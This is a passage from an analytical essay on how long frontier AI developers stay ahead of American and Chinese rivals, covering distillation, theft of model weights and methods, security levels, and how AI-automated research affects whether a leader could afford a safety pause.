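OpenAI led for 396 of the 435 days before Claude Fable 5 came out, partly because it kept replacing its own best model. Google led twice, for about three weeks or less each time. The margins were small, equal to between three weeks and two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. The latest change of leader is not statistically clear, since the 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) overlaps almost completely with the range for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9).

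Under the rule Epoch used for China, the nearest American rival was never much more than three months behind during this period, even though first place was held for six or seven months at a time. The gap was largest in mid-November 2025, when the best models from Anthropic and xAI were still below the level OpenAI had passed with GPT-5 on 7 August. Without the one-point allowance, the gap would have been seven months, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell 0.13 points short of a model OpenAI had released in April. This sensitivity to the rule is a good reason not to take a single lag figure too seriously.

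Companies other than the top two are much further behind. As of 1 September, only Anthropic and OpenAI had released a model that scored higher than the Chinese model Kimi K3. Google's best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 0.2 points lower than Kimi K3, though Flash is Google's line of smaller and cheaper models. A leader that watches only its American rivals could therefore overlook a Chinese company that is as close as some of them.

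### What about models that nobody outside has seen?

All these figures use release dates, so they miss the models that companies are still using only in-house. Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how much difference this makes. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, with restricted access, but according to the company's own report on the model, staff had been using it since 24 February. scaling01 estimates that it would score about 161 on the ECI, with a range from 158 to 166. (The February version may not have been identical to the one that Anthropic described in April.)

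Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before its restricted release and fifteen weeks before the public could buy a comparable model, Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's best released model on 24 February scored 156.2, so Anthropic may have been ahead from then until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, although the public record shows OpenAI in first place throughout. This is uncertain because OpenAI's staff presumably had GPT-5.5 Pro before their customers did. The fifteen-week delay is longer than the leading developer's lead over its nearest American rival has been at any time since spring 2025.

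A company considering a pause knows about its own unreleased models but has to guess at everyone else's. It might believe it is three months ahead when a rival already has a better model in-house. This makes the second condition for spending a lead, that the leader knows its position, hardest to meet among the American companies, where the lead is also smallest.

Counting unreleased models barely changes the backward-looking lag with China. If Mythos Preview counts from 24 February, the frontier passed Kimi K3's level nine days earlier than if only released models count. The forward-looking gap changes more. scaling01's trend line for China reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. If the fastest-improving Chinese companies keep up their pace, one of them will reach 161 in late December 2026. These dates are five to eight months after the release of Kimi K3,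 when the leader already had a model at that level. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American companies do more thorough safety testing before release, which could add another month to the true gap.

### Matching a score and building the next model

How long a leader can pause also depends on what a follower can do after catching up. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a Chinese developer that matched a paused leader's score might still be far from building the next model, because it would have no better model to copy.

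The blogger thezvi's median guess in *On Kimi K3* was that the model was six months behind overall. He thought it was closer in post-training, which refines a model's skills and behaviour, and further behind in pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. A developer needs strong pre-training to produce a much better model of its own.

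Lambert, however, thinks copying has become less useful as more training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. And according to scaling01, Kimi K3 matches Claude Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Good kernels make experiments faster and cheaper, so in at least one part of AI research the follower's own model is already as helpful as the leader's. None of this is very reassuring about American rivals, which have set records with their own models.

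A month of lead also represents more progress than it once did. As thezvi writes, "This is less months than before, but the months are denser now." At the current pace, three months of progress is 3.5 points on the index, more than twice as much as before reasoning models. A rival that was six months behind and is now three months behind may therefore be no closer in capability.

### What range could a planner defend?

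The best guess is that the leading developer is about one month ahead of its nearest American rival, though anything from zero to three months is defensible. Planners should also allow for the possibility that the rival is secretly ahead.

A reasonable estimate of the lead over the best Chinese developer is four to nine months, with six or seven as the best guess. The low end comes from Kimi K3 on its release day, and the high end from CAISI's tests and the November report. A planner who cares mainly about the ability to build the next model could argue for the upper half of the range.

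The estimated lead over open-weight models is four to ten months. The best guess is again six or seven months, but the top of the range is slightly higher because of the private tests. The lead varies by skill and is probably much smaller in web programming.

Greenblatt's figure of two to nine months, for a company that has only its own lead to spend, therefore fits the gap to China fairly well but is too high for the gap between American companies. Even a three-month lead over the nearest American rival leaves only two months to spend if the company keeps one month in reserve for after the handoff.

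## How do rivals catch up, by copying or by theft?

How long a lead lasts during a pause depends partly on how rivals have been closing the gap. Once the leader stops, a rival that relies on copying will eventually run out of new work to copy, while one that makes its own progress will continue as before. Most followers do some of each. They copy in several ways, from reading published papers to training on the outputs of the leader's models, and some may also steal the leader's work.

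### Ideas, and the people who have them

Followers can use published research at almost no cost. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, in a public paper in 2017, and their competitors have used it ever since. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on how companies with little computing power compete, argues that copied ideas probably do little to close the gap, partly because leaders also read what followers publish, so shared ideas speed up everybody.

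A successful product also shows rivals that something is possible, even if its maker explains nothing. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect. Once one company has succeeded with a new method, others are less likely to waste money trying it, because they know that it can work and roughly what to aim for. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information to go on. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, and some used several times less computing power for training. A leader can avoid giving this hint only by hiding what its system can do, which is difficult if it wants to sell the system.

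Staff spread ideas when they change employers or just talk, and some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to explain in casual conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts for the research organisation RAND about how a company's research secrets might leak. The experts thought even unskilled attackers could exploit human weaknesses such as careless conversation.

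Hiring researchers from rivals probably helps American companies catch up with each other more than it helps Chinese companies catch up with them. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

### Training on a rival's answers

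Distillation lets a follower learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes two kinds. In one, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next word. In the other, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. Companies that sell access to a model don't normally reveal enough about the probabilities for the first kind, so their rivals have to use the text.

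AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. Once they had an answer from o1, they could reuse it as often as they liked. This is attractive to a company that is short of chips, because its rival's computers do the part that takes a lot of computing power.

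In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a far larger scale, through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, judged DeepSeek's share too small to make much difference to its next model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, it estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That was enough to improve a model noticeably, since the open American model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data.

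### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made much broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

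For a leader considering a pause, the agencies' most important claim is that distillation is "the critical core" of how these companies develop AI. If that is true, the companies would struggle without American models to copy. But the agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and a company can collect a lot of data without depending on it.

Some of the advisory's details are also hard to square with the dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3.

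The advisory also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had said much the same in July. But Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only 37 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* concludes from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no impact on Kimi K3. The allegation could still be true, because Moonshot might have had time to add some data late in training, but five weeks is hardly long enough for Fable 5 to have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities.

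The Chinese government has denied the accusations and defended distillation. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the Americans had no actual evidence and were ignoring how soon Chinese models came out after American ones (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also said that many American companies distil from Chinese models. After the advisory, the ministry called the claims groundless and distillation "a common practice", and threatened countermeasures, according to the Associated Press (2026). Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports.

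The ministry is right that copying goes in both directions. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its model Inkling. This was lawful because Kimi K2.5 is open-weight. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

### How much of the catching up does distillation explain?

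An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The technical argument against the official's view is that distillation mostly helps a model get started. A developer shows the model worked examples of a new kind of problem until it can solve some of them, and then uses reinforcement learning (RL) to make it much better. At that stage, answers from another model can't replace the model's own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that most of the improvement comes from this later stage, so cutting off Chinese developers would not slow them massively. In its original work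 on R1, DeepSeek also trained a reasoning model by RL alone, without any worked examples to start from. This was less efficient and the result was a little odd, but it worked. (Zyphra distils from other companies' models itself, so the essay isn't entirely disinterested.)

Lambert makes a similar argument and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher for distillation. Open-weight models are now good enough to use as teachers, and some may be easier to learn from. A follower that lost access to Claude and GPT could therefore distil from open-weight models instead.

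Distillation can nevertheless save a lot of computing power. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's models on R1's outputs, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition where R1 itself scored 79.8 percent. Smaller models benefit less, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than on other work. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guessed that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power.

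### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

Chinese developers need such savings because they have far fewer chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve, so one might expect these developers to be years behind.

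A follower that has the same algorithms as the leader but always trains with a tenth as much computing power is only about ten months behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that each year, better algorithms roughly triple what a given amount of computing power can do, and the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold. Together, these make "effective" computing power grow about 15-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes log 10 ÷ log 15, or about 0.85, years.

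If distillation makes the follower's computing power go three times as far, the follower's disadvantage shrinks to 3.3-fold and the delay falls to a little over five months. That is within the four to nine months by which the best Chinese developer has usually trailed. On these rough numbers, distillation takes about five months off the lag, and losing it permanently would eventually add those months back. However, the threefold saving is only one reading of "several times", and the real figure may now be lower if Lambert is right that distillation is becoming less useful.

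The calculation also assumes that followers learn the leader's methods immediately, which they don't. Even a company that understood a new model on its release day would have to train its own, and Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long that takes. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the research. Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies find new methods faster than richer ones, and thinks distillation is the only form of copying that clearly helps poorer companies more. It concludes that poorer companies probably can't make up for the whole tenfold gap.

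Followers stay close partly because their own computing power keeps growing. In November 2025, Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* relayed a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Liu and Osawa's *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models*, DeepSeek has used chips from China's Huawei for some models but kept Nvidia's for its largest. The American government can restrict these supplies, and said in November 2026 that it would tighten its controls again, but a pause by one company would not affect the supplies.

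An American rival can buy the same chips as the leader, and it can stay within a month or two of the leader without distilling its models.

### Stealing weights and stealing methods

Only theft can wipe out a lead overnight. Someone who copies a model's weights, and has enough chips to run it, gets everything the model can do without any further research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. If a follower six months behind steals the leader's best model, the lead over that follower falls to zero. If the leader had planned three months of safety work on that model, the follower could skip it.

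A stolen method erases a lead much more slowly than a stolen model does, because the thief still has to train its own model. This requires chips, data and capable engineers. Similarly, the Soviet Union still had to build a bomb after its spies obtained American designs. If training takes three months, a method stolen on the first day of a three-month pause won't give the thief a new model until the pause is over.

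In the long run, methods can be worth more than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Anyone who stole it before it was published would have had no model to use, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. Such an advantage lasts from weeks to years, depending on how soon a better technique appears or someone else has the same idea.

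RAND grades the security of model weights by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

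A leader close to human-level AI would presumably be a top-priority target, so it would need SL5. In a 2024 study, RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, has since called for a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), aims for 2028 or 2029.

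The talk *Security*, published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that the security levels developers have reached aren't public. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had strengthened the protection of Claude Opus 4's weights. It designed the new measures to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not states that specifically target the company, so the measures fall below SL4. A leader that pauses in the next year or two should therefore assume that a determined state could steal its weights.

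There are a few documented cases of stolen or leaked AI secrets. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had leaked and could not be recalled, referring to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. None of these cases involved a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful spy has no reason to announce the theft and the victim may not notice it.

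Methods are even harder to protect than weights. A leading model's weights take up terabytes and a company can keep them in a few places, but the company's methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting methods from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would also slow safety research, so a leader that waits until the pause to introduce them will lose some of the time it wanted for that research.

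### What would dry up if the leader stopped?

When the leader pauses, followers get nothing new to copy, but they can still read its old papers, hire its staff, and distil from its current model as long as it is on sale. A follower six months behind still has six months of the leader's work to copy, so it can keep advancing for that long without any ideas of its own.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead of three followers, stops for three months and then resumes its normal pace. The first follower advances entirely through its own work. The second only copies, and always reaches the leader's level six months late. The third gets half of its progress from its own work and half from copying. The table shows the lead over each follower in months of normal progress.

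| Follower | When the pause begins | When the pause ends | Six months after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances alone | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Half alone, half by copying | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Only copies | 6 | 3 | 6 |

All three followers gain three months on the leader during the pause. They differ only later, when those that copy reach the point where the leader stopped and have nothing new to copy for three months. The leader then regains some or all of the lead it gave up. This is useful if the leader needs a lead after the handoff, but it doesn't give the safety team any extra time during the pause.

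A follower's dependence on copying matters more if the leader's pause is long. After six months, a follower that can advance alone passes the leader, while one that only copies catches up and gets no further. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent apparently sees Chinese developers as the second kind. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said on the day of the advisory, according to the Associated Press. If he were right, an American leader could pause for as long as it liked without losing first place to China. But Interconnects points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, even though much of Sonnet's quality came from distilling Opus. A student model can overtake its teacher if its developers also improve it in other ways, and Chinese developers have strong RL systems for doing so.

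A leader could also try to cut followers off on the first day, by withdrawing its best model or selling it only to customers it trusts. If this halved a follower's speed, the follower would gain only a month and a half during the three-month pause. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, an article in the newsletter Interconnected, gives reasons to doubt that the effect would last. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026. Chinese start-ups distil because they lack good training data, which China's small data industry doesn't yet supply. Large companies such as ByteDance and Tencent have data from their other businesses and depend less on distillation. Losing access would be "a temporary setback" for some developers, until they found or paid for other data. The September advisory has since added Alibaba to the accused, so the distinction between start-ups and large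 companies may be less clear than it seemed. But even a temporary setback could help a leader that needs only three months.

The larger problem is that followers copy from several companies. If Anthropic stopped development and withdrew Claude, Chinese developers could still distil from GPT and Gemini, and later from OpenAI's next model. They would run out of new models to copy only if all the leading American developers slowed down together. In a unilateral pause, the nearest American rival, which can advance without copying, would probably overtake the leader before the Chinese developers did.

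This also limits the *AI 2040* roadmap's argument that a leader with poor security loses little by slowing early, which is correct only if every close rival is a copier. If the leader's only rival copied everything three months late, a year at half speed would shrink the lead by one and a half months of full-speed progress, and the leader would regain that after speeding up again. Rushing would have achieved little, since the copier would have had the results three months later. But a rival that started three months behind and advanced on its own at full speed would pass the slowed leader after six months.

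But the same poor security makes a pause near human-level AI much more dangerous. The leader would keep its most valuable model in one place for months, while a thief could start using a copy immediately. If the chance of theft were 5 percent a month, it would be about 14 percent over a three-month pause. The leader would do better to slow down early and use the time to secure its weights, before it builds a system whose theft would be too damaging to risk.

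## What happens to a lead once AI does most AI research?

The same lead in months is a larger lead in capability when the leader is progressing faster. Today, a developer four months ahead has a somewhat better model than its follower. If AI did most of the leader's research and made that research ten times as fast, four months could bring as much progress as the 40 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

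For this reason, some people expect that whichever developer automates its research first will stay ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger version of this view, in which any capability gap "could only grow over time" once AI does the research, so that even a small lead would become insurmountable.

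### The arithmetic

Suppose two developers normally make the same progress each month and the leader is *L* months ahead. The leader reaches a threshold at which its research becomes *m* times as fast, and the follower reaches the same threshold *L* months later. By then, the leader has worked for *L* months at the higher speed, so the gap is *m* × *L* months of ordinary progress. If the leader pauses for *p* of those months, the gap is *m* × (*L* − *p*). The table shows this gap for an initial lead of four months.

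| Length of pause | No speed-up | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| 1 month | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 2 months | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 months | 1 | 3 | 10 |

With a tenfold speed-up, a leader with a four-month lead can pause for three months and still have a bigger advantage when the follower reaches the threshold than it had when it got there itself. With a threefold speed-up, it can pause for about 2.7 months without ending up with a smaller advantage.

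The pause is less safe than these figures make it look. While the leader is stopped, the follower narrows the gap from four months to one. The leader makes all ten months of progress in the final month, after restarting at full speed. If it finds at the end of the third month that it can't trust its system, it is only one month ahead, with or without a speed-up.

The lead measured in time doesn't grow if both developers get the same speed-up. Once the follower crosses the threshold, it also works ten times as fast, so it can cover a gap of 40 months' work at the old speed in four months. If its research became only five times as fast, it would need eight months. Even if the capability gap can only grow, then, the leader may not be able to pause for longer.

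In practice, the speed-up will be gradual. A follower a few months behind will have AI tools nearly as good as the leader's, and it may be able to buy some of them from the leader. Suppose the follower is four months of ordinary progress short of the threshold and already works at three times the old speed. It will reach the threshold in less than six weeks. By then the leader, working at ten times the old speed, will be only about 13 months of ordinary progress ahead.

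Copying also matters more when the gap is large. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research at a rate *a* and also closes a fraction δ of the gap each month by copying what the leader knows. If the leader stops with a gap of *G* months, the follower catches up after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) months. Suppose the follower's own research runs at the ordinary pace (*a* = 1) and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month (δ = 0.1). The follower then closes a four-month gap in 3.4 months, only slightly sooner than it would without copying, but it closes a 40-month gap in 16 months, less than half the time it would otherwise need.

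### Would research keep accelerating?

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would cause an "intelligence explosion", as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* recounts. That might not happen, because good ideas become harder to find. The table treats *m* as fixed, but it could rise as better AI builds even better AI, or fall as the easy improvements run out.

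Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, did much of the modern work on this question. Davidson and Daniel Eth asked what would happen if AI did all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. In such models, progress accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the amount of research that the same chips can do, because the extra AI labour more than makes up for the next doubling being harder. If each doubling of effort less than doubles that amount, each round of progress takes longer than the last.

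Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that the range of research tasks AI can do must also grow quickly enough. The older models imply that enough first-year computer science students would together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and so distinguishes the range of tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them.

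For progress to keep accelerating, both kinds of progress need a return above 1. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of simulations. A return of 1.07 would hardly produce an explosion, since each doubling of efficiency would take only about 4 percent less time than the one before, if efficiency is the limit and AI researchers don't duplicate one another's work. But the plausible range for this return runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At the low end, each doubling would take more than twice as long as the last, and at the high end it would take about a third less time. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, so better data could change the answer completely.

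The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides AI research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case, improvements in taste alone would not sustain an acceleration, since each doubling of the speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38 percent of simulations. These results are more cautious than those of the group's model for *AI 2027*, in which each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the last.

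The new model also accounts for a growing supply of chips, so progress can be fast even without that feedback. One of its creators estimated a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated coding within one year, and a 60 percent chance within three. A four-month lead would be a third of a one-year transition but only a ninth of a three-year one.

None of these forecasts is very reliable. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, criticises the AI Futures Project's model for depending too much on one uncertain parameter, which describes whether each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete comes more easily than the last. Changing this parameter could move the predicted arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

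In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that, with computing power fixed, gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index requires algorithms to become about 15 percent more efficient. They estimate that this takes about 15 percent more research effort. Progress can therefore sustain itself if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

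They put the actual figure at about 9 percent per point since coding agents launched in early 2025. They got this by spreading a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between two Claude models. They think the fourfold gain is probably too high, which would make 9 percent too high as well. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest point may have raised productivity much more than the first. On these numbers, self-sustaining acceleration hadn't begun by September 2026, but it could begin soon.

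### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but could run no more experiments, most of them might have to wait. But they could use that time to design better experiments or to learn more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the companies' mix of staff and chips changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if one input can readily replace the other and 0 if it can't replace it at all.

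Counting raw computing power gives an estimate of 2.58, which would allow an explosion driven by software alone. Counting the experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models gives an estimate of about zero, which would probably rule one out. The results differ because those models keep growing, so experiments at that size become more expensive even as chips become cheaper.

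The data can't show which result is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption is hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

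Another reason to doubt very large speed-ups is that some algorithmic improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Automated researchers might then discover excellent methods that their company doesn't yet have enough chips to benefit from.

If computing power is the bottleneck, *m* is small and a month of lead remains worth roughly what it is now. Each developer's speed-up would also depend on how many chips it has. A Chinese follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power might get a much smaller speed-up, so it could fall further behind in time as well as in capability. An American rival with as many chips as the leader would get about the same speed-up and stay as close in time.

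A leader could widen the gap further by selling its AI and investing the proceeds in more hardware. RAND modelled competition between blocs and found that under some conditions this lets the leader pull away permanently, while under others its competitors converge. A company that has paused could still earn money from its existing models and use it to buy chips.

### How far has automation gone?

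In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000 worth.

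OpenAI's 3.1 figure measures how long its agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts the same as one that spends eight hours making a discovery. The Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) wrongly described the figure as three days of research output.

OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so the agents were not the only cause.

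Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code rather than their value.

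In March, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even accurate figures of this kind wouldn't give the value of *m*, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and now goes eight times as fast, the whole job is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic has already run into this problem, since people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. OpenAI also expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use.

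Choosing what to do next may be the part of research that AI does worst. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and a separate copy of Claude judged that Mythos Preview would have chosen a better next step 64 percent of the time. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

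Progress in the finished models is harder to exaggerate, and so far it shows no dramatic acceleration. The best score on the Epoch index rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 162 in June 2026, or roughly 15 points a year, compared with the usual 14. More worryingly, the length of the longest tasks that AI can reliably complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Kokotajlo, in comments on the AI Futures Project's model, thought the faster growth probably came from companies scaling up reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same rate.

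The evidence therefore indicates that AI speeds up individual researchers' work, but nobody has shown that it makes AI progress as a whole even three times as fast. Unreleased models may already be more capable than released ones.

### What would a pause at the threshold cost?

In a simple model, a month's pause shrinks the leader's final lead by the same amount whether it comes before or after AI speeds up research tenfold. After the speed-up, each month paused gives up ten months of ordinary progress. An earlier pause gives up less at the time, but it also delays the speed-up by a month, so the leader still has one less month of fast research before the follower reaches the same threshold. The larger immediate loss from pausing later is therefore no reason to pause sooner.

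The leader may nevertheless be best able to slow down without being overtaken once its research has accelerated. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower can't overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. With a tenfold speed-up, the leader could use a tenth of its research capacity to match a follower still working at the ordinary pace, and put the rest into safety. To hold a four-month lead over the copier described earlier, it would need to move at 1.4 times the ordinary pace, or about 14 percent of its full speed.

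This works only until the follower also speeds up. To build a large buffer before then, the leader has to go well past the threshold. Suppose it is four months ahead and works for one month at ten times the old speed before stopping. It is then 13 months of ordinary progress ahead, but its system is ten months more advanced than the one it could have stopped with. A cautious company would want to do its safety work before making that advance.

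If the lead is small, the same acceleration hurts a company that pauses. Suppose the leader is only one month ahead of an American rival and stops for three months at the threshold. The rival reaches the threshold after one month and works at ten times the old speed for the other two, so when the former leader restarts, it is behind by 20 months of progress at the old speed. Without the speed-up, it would have been two months behind. Anthropic's report says of a pause by one company alone that "it would change who the front-runner is". That prediction is reasonable for a lead of one or two months, but not for a lead of six.

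### Could a leader hide its lead?

A company can use a new model for research without announcing it. Anthropic did this for six weeks with Mythos Preview, and another nine weeks passed before the public could buy a comparable model. If exclusive use of such a model made a company's research twice as fast as its rivals', those fifteen weeks would have added about three and a half months of ordinary progress to its lead.

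Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that a leading company has early access to its models and a large budget for running them. Competitors can buy the released version, but they may not be able to run as many copies, and by then the leader may have moved on to the next model.

As AI gets closer to automating research, companies have more reason to keep their best models to themselves. Chips that serve customers can't be used for research at the same time, and followers can't distil a model they have no access to. Public rankings could then show several companies close together even though one of them had pulled far ahead. But companies also need revenue, which gives them a reason to release their models, and staff who talk or change jobs may reveal what a company is hiding.

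Mistakes about who is ahead are also much more serious when a lead is hidden. If a developer reaches the threshold believing it is first, but a rival secretly crossed it a month earlier and has since worked ten times as fast, the developer is ten months of ordinary progress behind. It has no lead to spend on safety and cannot tell this from released models. OpenAI has proposed that governments require developers to report publicly how far they have automated their research. These reports would help expose such a gap if they covered models still in internal use.

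## Does a leader in a race have reason to slow down?

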